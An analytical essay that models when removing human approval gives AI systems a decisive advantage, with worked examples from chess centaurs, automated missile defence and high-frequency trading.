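# Where taking humans out of the loop gives AI a decisive advantage, and where it does not

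## What removing the human means, and when it pays

A human is *in the loop* if they approve each action before an AI system takes it, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Humans are *out of the loop* if no one takes part while the system acts, although people built it, gave it a goal and may read its logs afterward. The same software can run in all three ways. For example, if a program drafts replies to customers, a clerk can approve each reply before it is sent, watch the replies and stop any that shouldn't go out, or leave the program to send them unattended.

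Human approval takes time and adds wage costs, but it catches some mistakes. When actors compete, it matters which effect is larger. Suppose most people and organisations keep a human in the loop, but one actor, an *autonomy defector*, lets its AI act without human approval. Its rivals are *augmented humans*, people who work with AI but keep the decision. The defector might gain nothing, a modest edge, or a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that rivals who keep humans in the loop cannot compete in that domain. Several decisive advantages might add up to a *general lead*, an advantage across most of the economy or in overall power. They also might not, because an advantage in one domain, such as shooting down rockets, does not obviously help in another, such as developing drugs.

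### Gwern's economic argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern argues that the defector should usually win. The essay answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who distinguished tool AIs from agent AIs. A tool AI calculates which action would best serve some goal and shows the result to a person, so in practice it has a human in the loop. An agent AI does the same calculation and then takes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. He expected that very capable AI could remain a tool, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer that way.

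Gwern's economic objection begins with the point that people want results from a machine rather than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor wants to make a profit. As the AI gets faster, the human accounts for more of the total delay and eventually becomes the *binding constraint*, the one input or step that currently limits output, so that improving anything else changes little. Replacing the person can then be worthwhile even if the AI is worse in many respects, as long as it is better on cost or speed. Meanwhile, people who have little ability to check the machine's choices lose the skill to do the job without it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation, and they end up introducing more errors than they correct.

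Gwern acknowledges that unusual situations, regulation, fear of rare disasters and failures that affect a whole fleet at once may slow or even stop adoption. But he argues that the pressure to adopt agents will remain, and that people will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

That exception covers more cases than it seems to. What counts as "considerably worse" depends on how long the human takes, how much work is waiting and how much harm a mistake does, and we can put numbers on all of these.

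### Speed

The argument leans on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a step takes up a fraction p of the total time and somebody makes that step s times faster, the whole process runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Make the step instantaneous and the term p/s disappears, which leaves 1/(1 − p). Gwern's statement of the law has a small slip in it: cutting a step that takes 10% of the time down to nothing is supposed to raise output by "no more than 10%". The time falls by 10%, from 100 to 90, so output per hour rises by 100/90, or 11.1%. Nothing in the essay depends on this, but the two percentages drift apart quickly. A step that takes 90% of the time limits output to a tenth of what it could be.

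For a loop with a person in it, it is handier to write out the times. Let h be the time the human adds, m the time the machine takes, and w the time for which the outside world keeps everybody waiting. Together they make up the *cycle time*, the full time from observing a situation to seeing the result of an action. The human's part, h, is *decision latency*: the time between the moment a choice becomes possible and the moment somebody makes it. Removing the human speeds up the cycle by a factor of

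(h + m + w) / (m + w)

The speedup from removing the human depends on the human's share of the cycle, not on how long the human takes. Suppose the human needs 10 seconds, the machine 1 second and the outside world 1 second. A cycle takes 12 seconds with the human and 2 without, so the defector completes six cycles in the time its rival completes one. Now take a ten-year programme in which human decisions account for two years. Removing them saves two years but makes the programme only 1.25 times as fast.

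The person's share of the delay grows as the AI improves. In Gwern's example from high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision. If the firm keeps the person, it can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however much it improves everything else. Removing the person today would also double its speed. But if engineers first make the machine's half ten times faster, removing the person makes trading eleven times faster (1.1 divided by 0.1, counting the person's delay as 1), because the person now accounts for almost all of the remaining delay.

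This central part of the economic argument is sound, but it assumes that w is close to zero. When w is larger, the gain cannot exceed 1 + h/w, even with an infinitely fast machine. That limit is 11 for the ten-second decision and still about 1.25 for the ten-year programme.

The formula also somewhat overstates the defector's lead. Human time lengthens the cycle only when other work has to wait for it, so a manager who reads interim results during the next experiment adds nothing. A rival can also reduce h without eliminating it, for example with a better screen or a checklist that the approver knows by heart. If the 10 seconds fall to 2, the rival's cycle takes 4 seconds, and the defector is twice as fast instead of six times as fast.

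Whether an advantage of a given size is decisive depends on the reward. A lead of a hundredth of a second is enough if the first to act takes everything, as when two buyers go for the same bargain. Where output accumulates, a factor of 1.25 produces 25% more, which is useful, but a rival can keep competing for years at that disadvantage.

### Throughput

Many jobs involve no race against a rival but have more cases than people can handle. Ten reviewers who each clear 12 cases an hour clear 120 between them, whether the AI prepares 500 or 500,000. This is a limit of *labour scale*, the amount of work an organisation can do at once with the people available to do or check it. Removing the reviewers raises output until it meets the next limit. If the outside world can absorb only 300 cases an hour, because there are only so many customers or test benches, output rises to 300/120, or 2.5 times,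 its earlier level, however fast the AI is.

More generally, with R for what the reviewers can clear, M for what the machine can produce and W for what the world can absorb, the gain from removing the reviewers is

min(M, W) / min(R, M, W)

If R is not the smallest of the three, this equals 1. The reviewers were already idle for part of the day, so removing them doesn't speed anything up.

A rival can hire 15 more reviewers to go from 120 cases to 300. The defector's remaining advantage is that it doesn't pay reviewers, whose wages may be trivial compared with the value of a case or may use up the rival's whole margin. Hiring fails when the right people are scarce. Gwern's example is the US Air Force, which found it extremely difficult to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational pressure was turning the pilots it had into rubber stamps.

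The rival can also send its reviewers only the doubtful cases. If the ten reviewers look at 120 of the 300 cases and the rest go straight through, total output matches the defector's, and quality depends on how well the rival can identify the doubtful cases beforehand. Strictly speaking, the rival has then taken the human out of the loop for the other 180, so the line between defecting and managing sensibly is not always sharp.

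### Value

Speed and throughput say nothing about whether the work is any good. Let each case bring a benefit b, let a fraction e of the cases go wrong, and let each error cost c. Then N cases yield

N × (b − e × c)

Suppose each case brings a benefit of 1 and each error costs 20. With reviewers, 120 cases an hour at a 1% error rate yield 120 × (1 − 0.2) = 96. Without reviewers, 300 cases an hour at a 4% error rate yield 300 × (1 − 0.8) = 60, which is less despite two and a half times as many cases. The error rate without reviewers would have to fall to 3.4% to match the yield with them. Above 5%, the average case loses money, so handling more cases an hour increases the loss.

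In this example, "considerably worse" means an error rate of 3.4% against 1%. The defector can make more than three times as many errors per case and still match its rival, which is how Gwern can be right that an inferior AI working alone may displace a better one under human supervision. But the break-even error rate depends heavily on the cost of an error. It falls to 1.6% if that cost rises to 50, and increases to 12.4% if the cost drops to 5. At a cost of 5, the defector, with its 4% error rate, makes 240 against the rival's 114.

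The low-cost case is the worrying one, because whoever decides whether to remove the human counts only the damage they bear themselves. If an error does 20 units of damage and three quarters of that falls on customers or bystanders, the defector counts only 5. It will therefore remove the human and be better off, while everyone together gets 60 instead of 96.

The same average error rate can also carry very different risks. Ten reviewers tend to make different mistakes on different days, whereas copies of one program are liable to make the same mistake everywhere at once. A 4% error rate could mean twelve bad cases every hour, or it could mean that every case goes wrong for two weeks of an otherwise quiet year. A firm with thin reserves survives only the first. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before people could find the fault and step in, and treats the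 episode as unsurprising in a business where no firm can be profitable with many humans in its loops.

All of this assumes that the reviewers catch some errors. If they have come to approve everything automatically, the error rate is the same with or without them, and an AI that errs in 1% of cases yields 240 alone against 96 under supervision. Chess players have been testing for almost thirty years whether a human's approval still removes errors once the machine is much better at the task than the human.

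### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's best engines are far stronger (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*). A year after his defeat, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which two humans each consult a program but choose their own moves.

According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the chess program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not even grandmasters let the program do most of the playing but still contributed a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. Around 2007, human mistakes began to decide games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square, and the human's job has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

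*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes a set of tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which "centaurs", teams of people and programs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone, although the programs were already superhuman. A person can therefore still add something to a machine that is better than every person. By 2017 an engine could win such an event, with the best centaur in third place, though that result comes from a single tournament.

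Shoresh also built simulated centaurs by combining Maia, a network that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. He found that the pair had high potential for synergy in principle. Another network, which had no chess expertise, learned to recognise which partner had the advantage, and did so better than the expert. This is encouraging for mixed teams but less encouraging for the people in them, because programs supplied both the human-like moves and the judgement about when to use them.

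The remaining dispute is about correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, maintains that people still matter. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he writes that the best players do not let their computers choose their moves. His best example is a bishop move that appears to lose a piece, which he played against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian champion. Engines did not favor the move even after days of analysis, and they did not confirm that it wins until Edwards had them analyze the position several moves later.

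It is a good example, but it dates from 2017. Edwards (2023) is much gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He writes that neural-network engines have changed everything, that strong events now end without a single win, and that one of his own wins in the world final came from a clerical error. Of the final's 136 games, 119 were draws and thirteen were losses by one player, Steffen Bock. The blog post *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) discounts Bock's losses because he withdrew, and discounts another game because the loser resigned a level position. It classes two of the remaining three as one-move blunders, which leaves one game won by better play.

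The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a former champion during the event, and ten players shared the title. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws and announces a trial of a new scoring system to separate the players.

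The draws do not quite show that the humans are useless. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, then neither a human nor an engine can demonstrate an advantage at this level. Edwards challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish would do as well to prove it. The finals did not test this, because they were contests between people and included no unattended engine. Edwards also reports that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from high-performance computing, finished near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad, which hints that much of the strength comes from the hardware.

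Correspondence chess is about the most favorable setting for a human approver. Players lose nothing by thinking for a day, so h carries no penalty, and an approver who adds nothing at least does no harm. The same approver is a handicap when the player has only a minute on the clock, because the time spent on approval is then time the player needs.

### The right rival

Chess research shows why any claim about what removing the human is worth requires a test of the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 groups of studies, warn that an experiment in which people play better with AI than without it shows augmentation, but not necessarily synergy. For synergy, the pair must also do better than the AI alone.

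Announcements about autonomous systems often compare the machine with an unaided person, which mixes up the gain from having AI with the gain from removing the human. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes alone and 10 minutes with AI, and the AI by itself needs 8. The autonomous system is 7.5 times as fast as the unaided person, but only 1.25 times as fast as a rival who uses the same AI and keeps a human in charge of the decision. That rival gets 50 of the 52 minutes saved without giving up human approval. The better experiments on human-AI combinations, in medicine for instance, measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

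The comparison can also favour the defector. If the AI alone needs one minute and the pair still needs ten, because reading and signing take nine, then the rival's delay comes from the approval, and better AI will not remove it.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

In all three tests, the outside world sets a limit that the defector cannot raise by dismissing its own staff. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the most useful list of what sets that limit. The essay imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed and runs in millions of copies. With such AI, m almost vanishes from the formula. Amodei still rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out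 of planes gains little from more pilots, and some tasks similarly gain little from more intelligence. His guess at the limiting factors is as follows.

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to happen in sequence because each builds on the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help much, except perhaps in building a bigger accelerator sooner.
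- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies that orbit one another, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people with computers can today.
- Constraints from humans. Laws on clinical trials, habits and the behaviour of governments all slow things down, and Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
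- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

The speed of the outside world and the laws of physics enter w directly. Missing data and complexity act mostly through the error rate, because they set a minimum error rate for both the defector and the rival. Any of the five can make some task a *weak link*, a necessary task that other tasks cannot replace and that therefore caps total output. Economists have built growth models around this idea.

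Human constraints need more care, because some belong in h and others in w. Delay from an approver the defector employs belongs in h, but delay from a regulator, a patient who has to consent or a customer who has to sign belongs in w, because the defector cannot remove these people on its own. Counting every human delay as removable therefore overstates the gain. If a regulator's reading time accounts for one of the two years of decisions in the ten-year programme, the defector saves one year instead of two, and its speed-up falls from 1.25 to 1.11.

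Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, such as a laboratory method that makes animal experiments unnecessary or a better-run system of clinical trials. Only the physical laws are fixed. Suppose the ten-year programme still contains two years of removable human decisions, but the other eight years shrink to two. Removing the humans then cuts the programme from four years to two, which doubles the speed. Rivals who keep the approvals have the same AI and the same shorter wait, so the whole doubling comes from removing the approvals. A domain where removal gives little advantage now can therefore give a large one later, even if the approvers and the time they take stay the same.

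## Missile and rocket defence

Air and missile defence means shooting down missiles, rockets and aircraft before they reach their target. It is the clearest case of a domain limited by decision latency, because an interceptor launched a few seconds too late is useless. For this reason, navies and armies built automated defences long before modern AI. The software in most of these weapons follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, but crews have decades of experience with the same question of whether a person should approve each shot.

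### The time available

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile rises above the horizon. If the radar sits a metres above the sea and the missile flies at b metres, that happens at a distance of roughly

4.12 × (√a + √b) kilometres

A ship's radar 16 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 km away. The missile then takes 83 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

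In that time the defenders have to detect the missile, using several radar returns to distinguish it from waves and birds. They then classify it by its speed, height and course, and by whether it answers a coded radio query, as friendly aircraft are equipped to do. Finally, they assign a weapon, fire, and assess whether the interceptor hit.

Suppose the software needs 4 seconds from detection to assignment, and another 5 to assess a shot and fire again. The interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 2 km from the ship. (These are round numbers and don't describe any real weapon.) Against the fast missile, the ship has to launch its last interceptor within 23 seconds of detection. To leave time for a second shot after a miss, it has to launch the first within 9 seconds. The software uses 4 of those, which leaves a human approver 5. Against the slow missile,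 the last launch can come at 74 seconds and the first at 65, so the approver has 61 seconds.

Suppose eight missiles appear at once and an operator takes 5 seconds to approve each shot. If the missiles are slow, the operator clears all eight in 44 seconds. If they are fast, the operator clears three in time, and nobody fires at the other five. The operator could approve all eight shots with one button, but would then no longer be judging each target individually.

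A defender with no time for a second try also needs more interceptors to stop the same share of missiles. If an interceptor hits 80% of the time and misses are independent, one shot lets through one missile in five and two shots let through one in 25. The defender can get the two-shot result by firing two interceptors together at every missile. A faster defender fires the second only if the first misses, and so uses 1.2 per missile on average. With 48 interceptors, the slower defender can engage 24 missiles and the faster one 40.

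Longer warning removes most of the advantage of taking humans out of the loop. A ballistic missile from Iran takes more than ten minutes to reach Israel, so an officer can usually approve an interceptor launch without weakening the defence.

### What the crew still does

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is the last line of defence on many warships. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and can stop it. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about five seconds.

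Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, lets the captain choose how much of the firing to automate. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original US policy on autonomous weapons, describes in his book *Army of None* (2018) how crews write rules in advance about which tracked objects count as threats. They can then approve each launch, or set the ship to fire at whatever meets the rules while they keep a switch that blocks firing.

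The US Army's Patriot offers a similar choice on land. An operator starts each engagement in its semi-automatic mode. In its automatic mode, meant mainly for ballistic missiles, the system starts engagements itself and the operator can only prevent them.

Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets, which can reach the town of Sderot about 15 seconds after the alarm. It calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. Published accounts differ on whether a soldier must confirm every launch or can only stop it. In eight days of fighting in November 2012, by the Israeli military's count, 875 rockets fell in open areas, Iron Dome shot down 421 and 58 hit built-up areas. If it had fired at every rocket, it would have had about 1,350 targets instead of 480. A rival that required a soldier to approve each launch would save interceptors in the same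 way, because the saving comes from calculating where the rockets will land.

In the automatic modes, the crew is on the loop, meaning it supervises the system and can intervene. It makes its main decision earlier, when it chooses the rules and turns the mode on, because five seconds is enough time to stop a gun but hardly enough to investigate a target.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from that review.

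The exemption is fairly narrow and applies only to weapons that someone supervises. It covers local defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, and the weapon may select only objects as targets, not people. A separate clause covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The department's other rules still apply, including realistic testing and clear procedures for switching functions off.

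Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not ban autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this standard has no agreed definition and that the right level depends partly on the time available to engage. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers and says it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

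In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in September, and no new text had been publicly reported by early December, though one may exist. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the new version accepts that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both, so this seems true only if hand-written software doesn't count as AI.

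### Why automatic fire is workable here

Two things keep the error rate down in missile defence. There are few kinds of target, and they look unlike most other things in the sky. No airliner, for example, follows the arc of a ballistic missile. The defended area is also fixed, or moves with a ship, so commanders can tell friendly pilots where not to fly.

The high cost of not firing does the rest. Let p be the probability that an approaching object is a missile, L the loss if it is one and nobody fires, and F the loss if it is an innocent aircraft and somebody does. Firing is the better bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

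p > F / (F + L)

In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not fired at them, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Assume that failing to fire at a real missile attack would kill 37 people, and that only lives count. If the worst possible mistake is shooting down a friendly jet with two people aboard, the ship should fire once the chance of a missile exceeds about 5%. If the object might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is about 89%.

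In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had minutes to decide whether to fire, and they mistook the airliner for a fighter descending towards them, although the Navy's investigation found that the ship's own data showed it climbing. The case for automatic fire is weak wherever civilian traffic crosses the defended area, but requiring human approval does not reliably prevent such mistakes.

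### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British board of inquiry found that the aircraft had not answered the identification query, probably because its equipment had lost power, and that the battery had no working links to the headquarters that might have corrected the mistake. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

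On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Patriot made much the same error once with a person's approval and once without. The approval helped little because the crew had no source of information that the computer lacked. Kahn (2025) argues more generally, in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, that having a person oversee a machine gives a false sense of security, since people tend to over-rely on automated systems even when the evidence contradicts those systems.

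The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. It blamed the friendly-fire incidents on poor identification equipment, poor sharing of information between units, and largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one per million. Three people still died, because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles.

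The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That is sensible when nine missiles arrive over several weeks, but it would let some missiles through if fifty arrived in a minute. The right degree of autonomy depends on how heavy the attack is, which a crew may not know until the attack has started.

### Interceptor stocks

Once firing is automatic, the main limit on defence is the number of interceptors. CNN reported that during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American crews fired 100 to 150 interceptors from THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. The US expected to receive only 12 new ones that fiscal year, according to the same report.

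The war that began on 28 February 2026 used far more interceptors. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) cites CSIS estimates that American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 of about 2,330 Patriot interceptors and 190 to 290 of about 360 THAAD interceptors during the 39-day campaign, which ended with an April ceasefire. The estimated loss of Patriot stock was larger in late July, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). These are outside estimates, and the wide ranges suggest that the government publishes little data.

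Journal de l'Économie's *Trump revendique 19 ans de missiles intercepteurs utilisés en 7 mois* gives current Patriot production as 600 to 650 a year, shared between the US and its partners. That is fewer than two a day, while the campaign used 27 to 37 a day. At the article's own figure of 225 bought a year, the war consumed five to seven years of American purchases, not the nineteen it claims. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* cites CSIS for how long interceptors take to arrive after being ordered, which averages three and a half years for the most advanced Patriot interceptor and almost four and a half for THAAD.

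Replacing THAAD crews with software would not ease the shortage of interceptors. CBS News describes eight batteries, each with 90 soldiers and room for 48 interceptors. Loading every launcher once takes 384 interceptors, more than the US had before the war. Those left in April would have filled between one and a half and three and a half batteries.

Cost works against the defender too. Published estimates put an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so the interceptor costs 80 to 200 times as much. That ratio overstates the problem when the drone is heading for something worth much more than the interceptor, but an attacker with enough drones can still empty the launchers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the mission statement of the Pentagon's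 planned command includes "winning the cost exchange". Doing so depends on cheaper hardware at least as much as on faster decisions.

### From engagements to wars

Automatic fire has a decisive advantage against large salvos of fast missiles, because a force that requires a person to approve each shot can lose a ship in half a minute.

Its effect on a whole war is smaller. In the earlier example, a second try cut consumption from 2 interceptors per missile to 1.2. At that rate, the entire pre-war Patriot stock could stop about 1,940 missiles instead of about 1,165. This estimate is generous, because many targets give enough warning for a human to approve both shots. An opponent could still cancel the gain by building fewer than 800 more missiles, or by sending drones to use up the interceptors.

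A successful defence in one region can leave a country weaker in another. The interceptors fired against Iran are the same ones that American forces in the Western Pacific would need, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies expects the most depleted stocks to take three years or more to recover. Low stocks do not decide a war by themselves, however. ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) reports analysts' view that the US could still escalate to full-scale war with Iran if it wanted to. Factory output sets the pace for much of a war fought with interceptors, even if combat becomes the "hyperwar" too fast for human decisions that Husain, an AI entrepreneur, predicts in *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021).

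A military that took humans out of the loop would also surprise few rivals. The US has permitted supervised automatic defence for decades, and other countries operate Phalanx and Patriot too. The advantage is large only against a force that refuses to use automatic modes or has left them on standby, as the USS Stark had.

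## High-speed trading

A human approver in missile defence may have only seconds, but on a stock exchange a few millionths of a second can determine who gets a trade. Economists have measured how much those microseconds are worth.

### How a race starts

Most stock exchanges keep a continuous order book for each share, which lists standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Traders can add or cancel an offer at any moment. When a new order matches an offer in the book, the exchange's computer carries out the trade immediately at the price of the older offer. The computer handles messages from traders one at a time, in order of arrival.

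Suppose a trading firm is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01. Then the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, and everyone who follows that market can see that the share is now worth £10.05. Traders call the old offer a stale quote. The firm sends a message to cancel it, while three other firms send orders to buy. If a buyer's message arrives first, that buyer pays £10,010 for shares worth £10,050 and makes £40 at the seller's expense. Even if their messages arrive only a microsecond later, the other two buyers get nothing and the seller's cancellation fails, because the shares have already been sold.

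Economists call this latency arbitrage. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame it on the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and processes orders one by one. Even if all four firms see the news at the same instant and own identical equipment, the exchange has to process one message first. The seller has one chance in four of cancelling in time, and otherwise loses the £40. To recover those losses, it has to quote slightly worse prices to everyone, including pension funds that take no part in the race.

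### The London measurements

Ordinary market data include trades but not failed attempts, so researchers could see who won but not whether anyone else had been racing. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, over 43 trading days in 2015. The data, which Britain's financial regulator had requested from the exchange, contained about 2.2 billion messages with arrival times accurate to the microsecond.

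The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than cancel, and at least one attempt had to succeed and one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this time limit by adding the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the 29 microseconds the fastest traders needed to respond to an update, and they capped the total at 500 microseconds.

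Coincidence explains very few of these races. For an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, random arrivals would put two messages within 500 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book about 3.5 times a day. The researchers found 537 races a day, or about one a minute.

In high-speed trading races, the first successful message beat the first failed one by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by 5 to 10. A person needs roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to something on a screen. The margins are so small that in about 4% of races the message that arrived later won, because the exchange's computers passed it on slightly faster.

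The day's races in the average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume in the index. Six firms won 82% of the races but also accounted for most of the losses, so even the best equipment doesn't guarantee a win. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was showing a loss one second later.

The profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 for every million pounds traded. That is about £60 million a year for the whole British market. Aquilina and colleagues applied the same rate to global trading volumes and estimated profits of $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly they defined a race.

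The worldwide figure is a rough estimate because it is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange and assumes that other stock markets work like London's. It also excludes futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races occur, so the total for all markets is probably higher.

### Shorter races, same profit

Budish and colleagues had earlier studied an S&P 500 future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moves, the other should follow, and until it does, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough in 2005 but too slow by 2011.

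However, the profit per opportunity did not shrink, as Romero (2015) also notes in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. In most markets, competition reduces the profit on each sale, but here the profit depends on how far the price jumps, which faster computers don't change. Competition therefore only raised the speed a firm needed to win. In 2010 a company completed a $300 million cable between Chicago and the New York area that shortened the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders had to pay for it to stay competitive, until microwave links made the cable too slow as well.

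Removing the human gave trading firms no lasting lead over rivals that did the same. Firms had to do it to compete, and after that the advantage went to whichever had the newest connection.

### A large advantage and a small prize

A trading firm that keeps human approval would win essentially no races against a rival that has removed it, however good the firm's software is. Removing a 0.2-second approval from a system that reacts in 29 microseconds makes it about 7,000 times as fast, by the earlier formula for speed gains.

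But it wouldn't be missing much. A prize of $4.8 billion at 0.42 basis points implies about $114 trillion of share trading a year. The world's listed shares were worth roughly $70 trillion in 2018, so the races cost shareholders about 70 cents for every $10,000 of shares. Asset managers, who invest other people's savings, managed a similar sum. A fee of only 0.1% would earn them $70 billion, more than fourteen times the prize. The winners of the races also have to pay for their engineers and microwave links out of the prize.

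Slower firms can stay in the market, too. In London, participants outside the top six supplied 58% of the shares that changed hands in races, which means that they were often the ones with stale quotes. They lost 1.93 basis points on those trades. The top six lost 1.70 when somebody else caught their own quotes, so their speed protected them only a little. Outside the races, both groups made a small profit from quoting prices, 0.15 basis points for the slower firms and 0.35 for the fastest. (These slower firms are mostly automated as well, so the comparison is between machines and does not show how a human trader would do.)

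### What people still decide

People prepare the rules that the software follows in a race. Researchers choose which price movements to trade on and test the rules against past data, which can take weeks or months. Managers limit how many shares the firm may hold and how much it may lose before trading stops, and they can revise these limits every day. The owners decide how much capital to put at risk, and that decision usually stands for much longer. If a manager takes an afternoon to approve a strategy that will run for three months, the delay is well under 1% of that period.

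The races also require very little intelligence. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that catching them depends mainly on speed, and some firms build their trading rules into hardware to save time. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are far too slow because they generally take at least tenths of a second to answer.

If AI agents gain an advantage in finance, it will more likely come from finding better strategies, or from tasks that take a machine seconds and a person minutes. For example, an agent might read a company's results and trade on them before a rival's analyst has finished reading them. Waiting for human approval could make such trades less profitable, but there is little public evidence of what these agents earn when they trade unattended.

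In much of the agent use that financial firms report, people still make the decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions the bank DBS, where agents draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Each week, engineers at the payments company Stripe accept more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review.

### Knight Capital

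On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. It then failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, and some customer orders set off the old function. That function couldn't detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

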